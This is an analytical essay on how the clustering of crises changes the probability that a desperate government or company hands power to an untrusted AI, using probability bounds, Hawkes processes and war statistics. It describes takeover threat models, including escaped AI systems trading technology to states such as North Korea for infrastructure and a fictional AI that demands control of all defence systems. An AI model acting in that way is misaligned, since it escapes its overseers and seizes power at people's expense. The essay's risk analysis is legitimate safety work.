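# Correlated crises and the chance that a ruined actor enlists untrusted AI

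## Ruined actors, untrusted AI and the assumption that crises are independent

A government, army or company that expects to be destroyed may accept help it would otherwise refuse, including help from an AI system that nobody has good reason to trust. The chance that at least one actor does this depends partly on whether crises strike actors one at a time or many at once.

Suppose a government is losing a war and its front will probably break within months. Its leaders expect to lose office and perhaps their lives. An AI system running on servers outside the government's control offers to plan the defence, break into the enemy's networks and design better drones. In exchange, it asks for a data centre, a factory and the authority to run both. The government's experts test the system and report that it is very capable, but that they cannot tell what its goals are or whether it would obey an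 order to stop.

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described an offer much like this one in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In his version, AI systems that have escaped their developers approach states that lag behind in AI or stand outside the world system, such as North Korea, and trade technology for physical infrastructure. He granted that trust would be a problem and suggested that the AI could hand over some goods whose value the state can check immediately. He compared the state to the local groups who joined the Spanish against the Aztec empire, won, and then gradually fell under Spanish rule themselves. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman replied, "One might hope that", and then listed arguments that a persuasive AI could use.

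### The terms

A *ruined actor* is a government, faction, army or company whose leaders expect to lose power, the war or the business unless something changes. The definition depends on what the leaders expect, even if they are wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns of the temptation to invite AI into decisions about war because of perceived threats, which the sellers of the technology may have exaggerated. In a fictional scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the US Marine Corps University, fear of ruin leads to catastrophe, whatever the real prospects were. An American AI insists that only its own control of all defence systems can stop a Chinese AI. It assumes that control in May 2030, and the catastrophe follows within hours.

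An *untrusted AI* is a system that is capable enough to change an actor's fortunes, but whose aims or obedience nobody has been able to establish. "Untrusted" describes what people know about the system, so it may turn out to be perfectly loyal, and an actor can use it without coming to harm.

*Enlistment* means giving an untrusted AI real power (access, resources or authority) in the hope that it will avert ruin. Having a chatbot translate a captured document is not enlistment. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, separate two steps that enlistment usually combines: putting an AI system into military command, logistics or intelligence, and granting it "affordances", meaning permissions such as access to secret data or the right to act without human approval. The second step probably matters more, because people can still say no to a system that can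 only advise.

### Why a leader would take a bad bet

Political scientists call the behaviour that makes enlistment plausible *gambling for resurrection*. It means taking a bad bet because its losses fall on others, or on someone already ruined, while a win would save the gambler. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, derived it from a problem of supervision. Citizens want to stop their leader from starting foolish wars, but the leader knows much more about the situation than they do. They cannot judge whether a war looked sensible when it began, so they go by how it turned out, keeping leaders who win and removing leaders who lose. This rule deters foolish wars, but it sometimes removes a leader who made the best decision available. It also leads a leader to continue a war that is going badly, even when a well-informed public would end it, because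 he would lose office if he ended it now.

A leader who is losing a war can gain from a gamble that is bad for his country. Suppose he keeps office with probability 10% if he does nothing and the war ends in a negotiated defeat, and with probability 30% if he gambles. The country loses 20 units of whatever it values in a negotiated defeat. If he gambles, it loses nothing if the gamble succeeds, which happens 30% of the time, and 100 units if it fails. The country's expected loss is then 20 without the gamble and 0.7 × 100 = 70 with it, but the leader gambles because that improves his chance of keeping office. He would do the same if failure meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, since none of the extra loss reaches him. A secure leader, who would keep office with probability 90% by doing nothing, would refuse the same gamble.

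According to Game Theory 101's *Gambling for Resurrection* page, such a leader "has nothing to lose" by fighting on. Directors of an insolvent company can be in much the same position, because further losses fall mostly on its creditors.

The argument does not need an ignorant public, according to *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008). In the paper's model, everybody knows the state of the war. The leader cares only about office, which he keeps if more than half of the "selectorate" (the people whose support he needs) backs him, and each member is more likely to back him the better the war turns out. When he is behind, a small improvement in the outcome adds more to his chances than an equally small worsening takes away. With a selectorate of 200 and outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, a leader who is certain of an outcome of 0.45 has about a 24% chance of staying in office. A coin toss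 between 0.40 and 0.50 has the same average outcome but gives him about a 29% chance. The effect reverses for a leader who is ahead. A certain 0.55 gives him a 76% chance, while a toss between 0.50 and 0.60 gives him 71%. Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the winter of 1916–17, when its leaders began unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war.

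The difference between the two models matters a lot for enlistment. If Downs and Rocke's model fully explained the problem, a public that understood the war as well as its leader does could solve much of it. If Goemans and Fey are right, a leader and his supporters may know exactly how little his experts can vouch for the AI, and he may still be better off accepting.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI. Military leaders might estimate that they have a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI if they give weapon systems more autonomy, and a 99% chance of losing the war if they don't. The percentages are invented. The paper argues that rational leaders may accept the 10% risk, even if losing control means human extinction, because people at war often believe they are fighting for their existence. A leader who cared only about staying in office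 would accept far worse odds, because he would lose his job in either a defeat or an extinction.

Few real leaders can be that narrow, and the analogy with ordinary war is weaker here. Gambling for resurrection works because a large defeat is no worse for the leader than a small one. That might not hold with an untrusted AI, which could kill people whom a negotiated defeat would have spared, including the leader and his family. Kempkey and colleagues also suggest that conflict may make commanders more averse to new and unpredictable systems, since a failure in the middle of a war can be devastating. Commanders may prefer slower deployment of equipment they know to be reliable. So the theory gives a reason to expect some ruined actors to enlist untrusted AI, but no estimate of how many. Field data and experiments are needed to test whether leaders near ruin really gamble.

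### The independence baseline

The simplest calculation assumes that actors' crises are independent of one another. It uses the number of actors, *N*, and two probabilities. The *ruin rate*, *p*, is the probability that a given actor becomes ruined in a given year. The *enlistment rate*, *q*, is the probability that a ruined actor enlists untrusted AI.

A particular actor becomes ruined and then enlists with probability *pq*, so it avoids doing so with probability 1 − *pq*. If the actors are independent, the probability that all of them avoid it is 1 − *pq* multiplied by itself *N* times. What remains is the probability of at least one enlistment in the year, the *independence baseline*:

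1 − (1 − *pq*)^*N*

With 20 actors, a ruin rate of 5% and an enlistment rate of 10%, *pq* is 0.005. The probability that no actor enlists untrusted AI in a given year is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 0.905, so the baseline is about 9.5% a year. If the years are also independent of each other, the probability over ten years is about 63%. Nobody has measured these inputs, which are only illustrative. They show how a step that each actor has a 1 in 200 chance of taking each year becomes fairly likely for the group.

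*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a similar effect of numbers in ethics. It shows that when each agent in a group can alone take a step that affects all the others, and each follows his own judgment, the step happens more often than is best, even if every agent wants only the common good. A forum explainer of the same name gives the example of ten biologists who have sequenced the smallpox genome and must decide whether to publish it. A single optimist among them is enough for it to be published. Ruined actors are a worse case because the gambling leader, unlike the biologist who misjudges the common good, may judge it correctly and disregard it.

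The formula assumes that an AI worth enlisting exists and that the actors can get access to it. The *exposure window* is the period in which AI is capable enough to be worth enlisting but has not yet been shown to be trustworthy. Outside this window, the probability of enlistment is zero, however many governments are collapsing. The formula also gives every actor the same *p* and *q*, although these clearly differ between, say, Switzerland and a junta in the middle of a civil war. This simplification causes less error than the assumption of independence, because using average rates in place of unequal ones works fairly well as long as the actors' fates are unrelated.

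### Chance, common shocks and contagion

*Clustering* means that crises fall closer together in time than independent events would. Even independent events sometimes bunch up by chance. If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of ruin per year, one is ruined in an average year, but three or more are ruined in about 7.5% of years. Those years need no common cause, and the independence baseline already allows for them.

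A *common shock* is one event, such as a financial crash or a great-power war, that raises the ruin rate of many actors at once. AI can itself cause such a shock. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms that rely on the same software service. Their AI agents may act independently, but an agent that disrupts the service can cut off every firm's income, so the firms can fail in the same week even if they have no dealings with one another. Some fraction of AI incidents have this wider effect, and if *m* is their expected number, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*). The same expression approximates the baseline, since the illustrative case has 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 expected enlistments, and 1 − e^(−0.1) is again about 9.5%.

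*Contagion* occurs when one actor's crisis or choice itself raises the probability of another's. It can raise the ruin rate, as when a bank's failure causes its lenders to fail. It can also raise the enlistment rate, through a mechanism Shulman described to Patel. A government considering the AI's offer has to consider that if it refuses, some other government or organisation may accept. Once a rival has accepted, refusing looks even less attractive.

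A common shock and a contagion can produce the same run of closely spaced crises. After a common shock, removing the first crisis would still leave the other actors in trouble, because the crash or war hit them directly. Under contagion, rescuing the first actor may save the rest. Both processes violate the baseline's assumption that crises are independent, and the size and even the direction of the resulting error depend on what the actors share.

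### Published estimates

A short search of papers and forum posts found no published estimate of the probability that at least one ruined actor enlists untrusted AI, but it may have missed one.

Kempkey and colleagues come closest. They ask whether wars other than those between great powers (civil wars, proxy wars, wars among smaller states) add to the danger of losing control over advanced AI, and they describe three ways they might. Time pressure and scarcity may push a side to deploy AI before it is safe. A state that has run out of people after long fighting may hand administrative and command work to AI. Outsiders may also find it hard to see what is happening in a war zone, or to intervene there, once something has gone wrong. For the other two dangers, escalation to great-power war and catastrophic terrorism, they break the risk into factors and judge each one. They don't do this for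 loss of control because they think even rough numbers would give "false precision". They are also unsure whether war adds much to the pressure that peacetime competition in AI will create anyway.

They treat their pathways separately and point out that this can make the total too low or too high. It is too low when pathways reinforce each other, and it may be too high because a common driver, above all the spread of AI capability, may be counted more than once.

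Forum writers have estimated the probabilities of related events. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes*, an entry in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates that if AI reaches general human ability by 2070, the probability of an existential catastrophe is about 6% through loss of control and about 12% through all AI-related causes. These figures measure existential catastrophe, whereas an enlistment might lead to one or have little effect. The 6% also includes catastrophes in which no actor was desperate. *Catastrophe through Chaos*, another forum post, is closer to the question of enlistment and follows the same logic as the baseline. It describes a period in which many actors under time pressure each behave plausibly, and at least one part of the "powder keg" explodes.

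The gap may be partly due to how the field divides AI risks. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates "misuse" risks, which come from human decisions, from "accident" risks such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. When a ruined actor enlists untrusted AI, the misuse may become an accident, so specialists in either kind of risk could reasonably leave the problem to the other.

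### What can be measured

There is no estimate to test, so the answer has to be built from its parts, which vary widely in quality. The ruin rate is the easiest part to measure because wars, coups and company defaults leave dated records, which also show how much crises cluster. These records are still only proxies, since ruin here means ruin that leaders expect, and some leaders who expected it escaped and don't appear in the data.

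There is no such record for the enlistment rate. Any value for it has to be inferred from other risky choices that people made when they were close to ruin, and the result depends on which people are studied. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a forum post, lists leaders whose interests differ from those of their state as one cause of war. If such leaders get into more wars, they will be over-represented among the ruined, and a study of typical leaders would underestimate *q*. The estimate of the exposure window depends on forecasts of AI capability and of progress in checking AI systems' goals.

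Of all these inputs, the enlistment rate *q* adds the most uncertainty to the answer. With 20 actors and a ruin rate of 5%, the baseline is about 1% a year if *q* is 1% and about 40% a year if *q* is 50%. The theory of gambling for resurrection rules out neither value of *q*.

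## What probability theory says clustering does to the chance of at least one enlistment

Clustering makes at least one enlistment less likely if it changes when crises happen but not how often. A wave of crises produces many desperate leaders at once, but if the average ruin rate stays the same, other years must be quieter, and an enlistment is unlikely in those years.

Two coins show the effect. When they are tossed separately, the chance of at least one head is three quarters. Gluing them together with both heads facing the same way leaves each coin's chance of heads at one half, but lowers the chance of at least one head to one half, because the heads always come together.

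Clustering can still raise the risk if it adds crises or makes ruined leaders more willing to gamble. The mathematical results below hold for any ruin rate and enlistment rate, but the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

### Twenty actors and one shock year in ten

The independence baseline has 20 actors, with an average ruin rate of 5% and an enlistment rate of 10%. If one year in ten brings a common shock, and the ruin rate is 32% in a shock year and 2% in a calm year, the average is still 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05. The actors' outcomes are independent within any single year, so they are correlated only through the kind of year they share.

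In a calm year each actor becomes ruined and enlists with probability 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 3.9%. In a shock year each actor's probability is 0.032 and the chance of at least one is 47.8%. Weighting the two kinds of year by how often they occur gives 8.3%, compared with 9.5% in the baseline.

In the baseline, the chance of at least one enlistment is 9.5% in each year of a decade. With shocks, a typical decade has one bad year, when the chance is 38.3 percentage points higher, and nine calm years, when it is 5.6 points lower. The reductions in the calm years add up to 50.5 points, which is more than the increase in the bad year.

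The shock year can't make up the difference because some of its enlistments are second or third ones, which add to the count without changing whether there was at least one. It averages 0.64 enlistments, but the chance of at least one is only 47.8%. Clustering leaves the overall average at 0.1 enlistments per year, but it raises the average among years with any enlistments from 1.05 to 1.20.

The size of the reduction depends heavily on the enlistment rate, *q*. If *q* is 1%, clustering barely matters because two enlistments in the same year are so rare, and the yearly chance falls from 1.00% to 0.98%. If *q* is 50%, the chance falls from 39.7% to 26.1%.

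### The proof

The probability that a given actor becomes ruined and enlists in a given year is *x* = *pq*. With a common shock, *x* varies from year to year but is the same for all *N* actors within a year. Once *x* is known, the probability that nobody enlists that year is (1 − *x*)^*N*.

That expression is a convex function of *x*. Its second derivative, *N*(*N* − 1)(1 − *x*)^(*N* − 2), is never negative, so its graph bends upwards and a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Writing E for an average over years, this gives:

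E[(1 − *x*)^*N*] ≥ (1 − E[*x*])^*N*

The left side is the true probability that nobody enlists, and the right side is the probability under a model that assumes independence. In the example they are 0.917 and 0.905. For two or more actors, the two sides are equal only if *x* is the same every year, meaning there are no shocks. So a common shock that leaves the average of *x* unchanged always lowers the chance of at least one enlistment, however rare or severe.

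### Different actors, several shocks and contagion

Real actors differ in how exposed they are and share more than one source of trouble, but the result still holds. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) introduced a form of positive dependence that covers both complications. A set of random variables is *associated* if any two non-decreasing functions of the whole set have a covariance of zero or more. Loosely, any two measures that rise with the variables tend to be high together. The 1966 report deals with variables that take finitely many values, and *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) develops the general theory.

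To apply it, give each actor a variable that equals 1 if the actor doesn't enlist untrusted AI in a given year and 0 if it does. Take the first actor's variable and the product of all the others. Both are non-decreasing functions of the set, so their covariance can't be negative. The probability that everyone refrains is therefore at least the probability that the first actor refrains, multiplied by the probability that all the rest do. Splitting off the remaining actors one at a time in the same way gives:

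P(nobody enlists) ≥ P(actor 1 does not) × P(actor 2 does not) × … × P(actor *N* does not)

The right side is again what an independent model gives, this time with a separate probability for each actor.

Association is often easy to check. Esary and his co-authors proved that independent variables are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are too. Suppose each actor's enlistment depends on the severity of a financial crash, the severity of a war and chance factors specific to that actor, all independent of one another. If a worse crash or war never makes any actor less likely to enlist, the enlistments are associated.

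The idea of association was developed to study the reliability of machines. A machine that works only if every part works is like a group that stays free of enlistments only if every actor declines to enlist. When the parts are associated, multiplying their separate reliabilities gives a figure that is either too low or exactly right, so it never overstates the machine's reliability. For the same reason, the independence baseline never understates the chance of at least one enlistment, provided that its averages are correct.

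Contagion can also produce association. In *Dependence Properties of Dynamic Credit Risk Models*, Bäuerle and Schmock (2012) studied models in which companies share economic conditions and one company's default can raise the default rate of others, and showed that the default times are associated under fairly mild conditions. If each company's own probability of default by any given date stays fixed, the defaults then tend to bunch together. The first tends to come later than it would under independence, or at least no earlier, and the last tends to come no later.

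One of the conditions is that a default never lowers another company's default rate. Governments and armies can easily violate the equivalent condition, since one side's collapse in a war often rescues the other. A fall in the oil price may ruin an exporter and save an importer. In such cases the chance of at least one enlistment can be higher than in an independent model with the same averages.

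### How far dependence can move the answer

Such rivalries can't raise the chance much in the 20-actor example. Whatever the dependence, the chance that at least one actor enlists is at least the largest single actor's probability and at most the sum of all the probabilities. With 20 actors at 0.5% each, the limits are 0.5% and 10%. The baseline of 9.5% is close to the upper limit, so if the averages are right, dependence can add only about half a percentage point but can remove up to nine.

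The upper limit applies if no two actors ever enlist in the same year. The lower limit applies if all 20 enlist together in one year out of 200 and nobody enlists in any other year. In the second case, the effect of group size that Bostrom and colleagues describe would disappear, because 20 governments that always decide alike are no more likely than one to make a mistake.

Such perfect agreement is hard to imagine, even in a global disaster, because leaders facing the same ruin may decide differently. Suppose all 20 actors are ruined together in 5% of years and safe in the rest, and each ruined leader independently has a 10% chance of enlisting untrusted AI. The chance of at least one enlistment is then 0.05 × (1 − 0.9^20), or 4.4% a year, which is less than half the baseline and nearly nine times the lower limit.

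Knowing the covariance between each pair of actors' enlistments can narrow this range. Löwe and Vermet (2014), in *Large deviation upper bounds for sums of positively associated indicators*, note that researchers often tacitly assume that the probability that none of several associated events happens is close to what it would be if the events were independent. They cite a theorem by Boutsikas and Koutras that the error in this approximation is at most the sum of the covariances of all pairs of events.

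In the example, two given actors both enlist in the same year with probability 0.000106, compared with 0.000025 if they were independent. The difference, 0.000081, is the covariance for that pair. The 20 actors form 190 pairs, so the covariances add up to about 0.015. Clustering can therefore lower the chance by at most 1.5 percentage points, from 9.5% to 8.0%, and the true value of 8.3% is close to that. The theorem is much less useful when the dependence is strong. Löwe and Vermet point out that the bound on the probability of no event can then exceed 1, in which case it rules nothing out.

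Investors have traded on this effect for years. In a first-to-default contract, a seller insures a buyer against only the first default among a basket of companies. GlobalCapital's *First-To-Default Baskets*, written by two JPMorgan strategists, explains that the seller earns a higher premium when the companies' defaults are less correlated. The premium is roughly the sum of the premiums for insuring each company separately if defaults are independent, but only the premium for the riskiest company if the companies always default together.

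The strategists compare two baskets of five companies with similar credit quality. The basket spread over five sectors, with a correlation of about 25%, pays 0.45 percentage points a year more than the one with several car companies and a correlation of about 55%.

Their article also shows that dependence matters little when one member of the basket carries most of the risk. In another basket, four companies each cost 1% a year to insure and a fifth, much weaker one costs 10%. The premium for the first default must lie between about 10% and 14%, however the defaults are related. Likewise, if one reckless government accounted for most of the risk of enlistment, the chance of at least one enlistment would hardly depend on whether its crises coincided with those of other governments.

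### The chance of several enlistments

Clustering lowers the chance of at least one enlistment but raises the chance of several. In the 20-actor example, it raises the probability of two or more enlistments in the same year from 0.45% to 1.4%. About 95% of the years with two or more enlistments are shock years, although only a tenth of all years are. In a year with at least one enlistment, the probability of another is about 17% with clustering and about 5% without.

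Correlation can have far larger effects on rarer combinations. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. With 14 independent advisers, all of them are wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a latent correlation of 0.2, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. An independent panel splits visibly on about 95% of questions, compared with about 82.5% at a correlation of 0.2 and 63% at 0.5.

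Which of these probabilities matters more depends on what an enlistment does. If a single untrusted AI with real power could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the chance of at least one enlistment matters more, and clustering at a fixed average makes the world slightly safer. If outsiders can usually contain one enlistment but would struggle with three at once, the chance of several at once matters more, and clustering makes the world more dangerous. If each enlistment does a fixed amount of harm, clustering makes no difference, because the average stays at 0.1 enlistments a year.

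### When a shock changes the enlistment rate

The calculations so far assume that *q* is 10% in every year. A shared crisis might raise it, because a general collapse leaves fewer ordinary rescuers, or lower it, because some allies and lenders step in together. We need field data and experiments on behaviour near ruin to tell which is more realistic, but the arithmetic shows how much the answer matters.

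The quantity to get right is the average of the product *pq*, which is generally different from the product of the averages:

E[*pq*] = E[*p*] × E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *q*), is positive if ruined actors are more willing to enlist in years when more actors are ruined, and negative if they are less willing.

Suppose that *q* doubles to 20% in shock years and stays at 10% in calm ones. The chance of at least one enlistment in an average year rises from 8.3% to 10.9%, which is above the original baseline of 9.5%. If *q* instead halves to 5% in shock years, the chance falls to 6.3%. In this example, *q* has to be about 14% in shock years to offset the reduction from clustering, which means ruined leaders have to be about 40% more willing to enlist than in calm years.

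| Enlistment rate in shock years | Average number of enlistments a year | At least one enlistment | Two or more enlistments | At least one, in an independent model with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.068 | 6.3% | 0.47% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.100 | 8.3% | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| 14% | 0.126 | 9.5% | 2.3% | 11.8% |
| 20% | 0.164 | 10.9% | 3.8% | 15.2% |

Every row uses 20 actors, one shock year in ten, ruin rates of 32% in shock years and 2% in calm years, and an enlistment rate of 10% in calm years. The last column is higher than the third in every row because Jensen's inequality holds for any average.

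Whether clustering raises the chance of at least one enlistment depends on which independent model is used for comparison. When *q* doubles in shock years, an analyst could reasonably build at least three such models. One uses the calm-year *q* of 10% and gives a 9.5% chance, so the true 10.9% looks like an increase due to clustering. Another uses the average *q* over all years, which is 11% because only one year in ten is a shock year. That model gives a 10.4% chance, so clustering seems to add a little.

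A historian who averages *q* over all ruined actors gets a higher value, because shock years are a tenth of all years but contain 64% of the ruined actors. The average is 0.36 × 10% + 0.64 × 20% = 16.4%. With this value, the independent model gives 15.2%, and clustering appears to lower the risk by more than four points.

The historian's average is the correct one for this purpose because it already includes the covariance. It also separates two effects that the other comparisons mix together. The greater willingness in shock years raises the number of enlistments from 0.1 to 0.164 a year, and the bunching then makes some of them coincide. The claim that correlated crises make an enlistment more likely is false if it is only about the timing of enlistments, rather than their number, and the crises are associated.

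### Estimates from calm years

An analyst with data only from calm years would make a worse mistake than assuming independence. He would estimate a ruin rate of 2% and a 3.9% yearly chance of at least one enlistment, less than half the true 8.3%. If *q* also doubles in shock years, he would miss nearly two-thirds of the risk.

This can happen without any carelessness. If shocks arrive independently with a 10% chance each year, about 35% of ten-year records and 12% of twenty-year records contain none. Even a good test for clustering would usually find nothing wrong with such a record, because crises within calm years are independent in this example.

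Economists call this the peso problem. In the early 1970s, Mexican bank deposits paid much more interest than comparable American ones, although the exchange rate had not moved for many years. The gap looked like an anomaly based on those years alone. Mexico let the peso float in 1976, and it fell by 46%.

The error can also go the other way. About 26% of ten-year records contain two or more shock years. With exactly two, the estimated ruin rate is 8%, and a model that assumes independence gives 14.8%. In this example, ignoring the dependence while using the right average produces an error of only 1.2 percentage points, whereas an unlucky decade of data produces an error of between four and seven. A long record, or a reasoned estimate of how often shocks occur, therefore improves the estimate more than a sophisticated model of how crises are related.

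### Contagion and the first enlistment

Statisticians often describe contagion with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The standard example is an earthquake followed by aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) write in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* that the model's most developed uses are in seismology and finance.

The rate of events at time *t* is

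*λ*\*(*t*) = *λ* + the sum of *μ*(*t* − *T*) over all past events, each at its own time *T*

The constant *λ* is the background rate, and *μ* describes how much each event raises the rate and how quickly that increase fades. Each event directly triggers an average of *η* further events (the branching ratio), which can trigger others in turn. If *η* is below 1, a background event leads to an average of 1/(1 − *η*) events in total, including itself, and the long-run rate is *λ*/(1 − *η*).

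Suppose first that the events are enlistments and that ruined actors copy one another. Before the first enlistment there are no past events, so the sum is empty and the rate is just *λ*. The probability of at least one enlistment within a year is therefore 1 − e^(−*λ*), which doesn't depend on *μ*. With a background rate of 0.1 a year, the chance is 9.5% however much actors copy one another. A branching ratio of 0.5 would double the long-run number of enlistments to 0.2 a year, but each additional enlistment would follow an earlier one.

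This calculation keeps the background rate fixed, so copying adds to the total. If we instead hold the total at 0.1 enlistments a year, a branching ratio of 0.5 means that half of them are copies. The background rate is then only 0.05, and the chance of a first enlistment within a year is 4.9%. Bäuerle and Schmock make the same kind of comparison when they find that the first default tends to come later under contagion, since they keep each company's default probability fixed.

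Contagion of crises works differently because it creates more ruined actors before anyone has enlisted an untrusted AI. A model of it needs two types of event, crises and enlistments. *Perfect Sampling of Multivariate Hawkes Process* (2020) describes the general case, in which an event of any type can raise the future rate of every type. For a first enlistment, the important effect is that a crisis can raise the rate of further crises.

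Suppose that one actor a year, on average, is ruined by causes outside the group, that each crisis directly triggers 0.5 others on average, and that each ruined actor enlists with probability 10%. Let *u* be the probability that a wave of crises started by one ruined actor ends without any enlistment. For this to happen, the first actor has to refrain, with probability 1 − *q*, and every wave that its crisis triggers has to end without an enlistment as well. If the number of triggered crises follows the usual Poisson distribution, *u* satisfies:

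*u* = (1 − *q*) × e^(−*η*(1 − *u*))

With *q* = 0.10 and *η* = 0.5, the solution is about 0.824. A wave therefore has a 17.6% chance of leading to at least one enlistment, compared with 10% for an isolated crisis. At one new wave a year, the yearly chance is 1 − e^(−0.176), or 16.1%. This simple version assumes that each wave ends in the year in which it began and that the group never runs out of actors to ruin. Both assumptions probably make the figure somewhat too high.

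In these examples, copying and contagion of crises each double the average number of enlistments, from 0.1 to 0.2 a year. Copying leaves the chance of at least one enlistment in a year at 9.5%, while contagion of crises raises it to 16.1%. Because of bunching, both figures are below the 18.1% given by an independent model with the same average of 0.2.

After the first enlistment, the two kinds of contagion can reinforce each other. An army that enlists an untrusted AI and starts winning may ruin its neighbours, giving them reason to enlist one too. The enlistment could also go badly enough to scare others off doing the same. Laub and colleagues describe a variant of the Hawkes process in which each event lowers the rate of later ones for a while. Both effects begin only after a first enlistment, so neither changes the chance that one occurs.

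This argument has an important gap, because only past events can raise the rate in a Hawkes process, while leaders also react to what they expect or wrongly believe. Shulman's example was the fear that a rival will accept the AI's offer. A false report that a rival has already accepted could have the same effect. In the model, such fears belong in the background rate, so they can lead to the first enlistment. If they raised every ruined actor's enlistment rate from 10% to 20%, the baseline chance of at least one enlistment among 20 actors would rise from 9.5% to 18.2% a year, even though nobody had yet enlisted an untrusted AI.

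## Statistics of war: do wars start in clusters?

Wars between states have started about as irregularly as they would if each began independently of the others. The number of states at war has varied much more, because a few wars drew in many states at once. Leaders become desperate when their own state is losing, so the number of states at war matters more than the number of wars starting for the chance that a leader enlists untrusted AI.

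War records bear on the ruin rate, although many states enter a war without coming anywhere near ruin.

### What independent wars would look like

A *Poisson process* is a model in which a new event is equally likely at any moment, however recently the last one happened. If wars started this way, at an average of one every 1.91 years, no war would start in 59% of years, one would start in 31%, and two or more would start in 10%. The probability that the next war is more than *t* years away would be e^(−*t*/1.91), which is 7% for five years. Contagion would produce more short gaps between the starts of wars than this and, at the same average rate, longer quiet spells.

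Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, proposed in the 1940s that wars follow this model. According to American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, he worked on his collection of war data from about 1940 until he died in 1953.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested whether wars start at random, as in a Poisson process. It used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The gaps between one war's start and the next ranged from 0 to 18 years and averaged 1.91. Clauset fitted the curve that a Poisson process predicts for these gaps, then simulated many records from the fitted model. About 13% of the simulated records departed from the model at least as much as the real one did (*p* = 0.13). This method usually rejects a model when that figure is 10% or less, so the test did not reject the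 Poisson process, though the result was close to the threshold.

The test could detect a run of bad years, but not a cluster of wars within one year. Clauset's curve covers only gaps of a year or more, so it leaves out wars that started in the same year. A one-year shock, like those in the 20-actor example, would mostly add wars to a single year. If each year is independent of the others, the gaps between years with at least one new war follow the predicted curve however many wars share a year.

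The 18-year gap also fits the model badly. At a constant rate, a record of this size would contain a gap that long only about 1% of the time. But it is one gap out of 94, so it barely changes the curve or the result. The gap is weak evidence against the model, since almost any record has some unusual feature.

Clauset also looked at the period from 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began, or about one every 2.7 years, compared with one every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 as a whole. He defines large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. He kept the real starting dates, reassigned the wars' death tolls at random and found at least one equally violent 27-year stretch in 10.7% of the simulated histories. Two other versions of the simulation gave similar results. The version with real starting dates already includes any bunching of wars in time, so it shows only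 that large wars didn't bunch much more than wars in general, not that wars start independently.

### Five centuries of large conflicts

A longer record gives the same result. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, including civil wars and the mass killings of some dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb tested timing only on the 504 conflicts from 1500 onwards, because records from antiquity are patchy.

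They concentrated on conflicts with more than 25,000 casualties and found that the gaps between them closely followed the predicted curve. They also checked the order of the gaps, because a record with the right mix of short and long gaps can still be clustered if the short ones come together. The length of one gap did not help to predict the next. Finally, they divided the period into equal intervals and could not reject the hypothesis that a conflict was equally likely to fall into any of them.

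However, Cirillo and Taleb merged related conflicts before testing. They treat the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France as parts of one event, the Second World War. They say that these were not independent and that the Poisson result depends on merging such cases. Merging is reasonable when the question is whether humanity has become more peaceful, but for counting ruined actors, it removes much of the clustering before the test.

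### Pairs of rivals

Within a single pair of rival states, conflicts do come in bursts. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 gaps from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same two states. Its data cover conflicts between states from 1816 to 2014, including threats and displays of force as well as wars.

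These gaps follow a *power law*, with many more very long gaps than a Poisson process would produce. Between about 250 days and 55 years, the frequency of a gap of length *x* is proportional to *x*^(−1.3), so a gap twice as long is about 2.5 times rarer. Under such a law, two states become less likely to clash again the longer they stay at peace.

Mixing pairs of countries that clash often with pairs that rarely do could produce a similar pattern even if each pair had its own constant rate. Okamoto and colleagues therefore tested seven pairs separately, including India and Pakistan, and Iran and Iraq. The power law was plausible for all seven, and the test ruled out a constant rate for three. Each pair had only 20 to 39 gaps, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

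When Okamoto and colleagues ignored which states were fighting and treated all conflicts worldwide as one sequence, the Poisson curve fitted better than the power law in each of the five eras they examined. The two results are compatible because a mixture of many independent streams of events, with none dominant, looks like a Poisson process even if each stream is bursty. A worldwide test can therefore miss strong clustering within a pair of states.

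### Do wars spread?

A worldwide test also leaves out geography. If wars moved from one region to another while the total stayed steady, their timing would look random even though each war made war more likely in neighbouring countries.

Houweling and Siccama (1985), in *The Epidemiology of War, 1816-1980*, tested whether wars cluster using a method from the study of disease. The method tests for "time-space interaction", a tendency for cases close together in time to also be close together on the map. They found significant interaction in both outbreaks of war and participation. A permanently violent region would not produce this on its own, because its wars could fall at any time. A regional shock such as the collapse of an empire would be enough, so the result shows local clustering but doesn't show that one war caused another.

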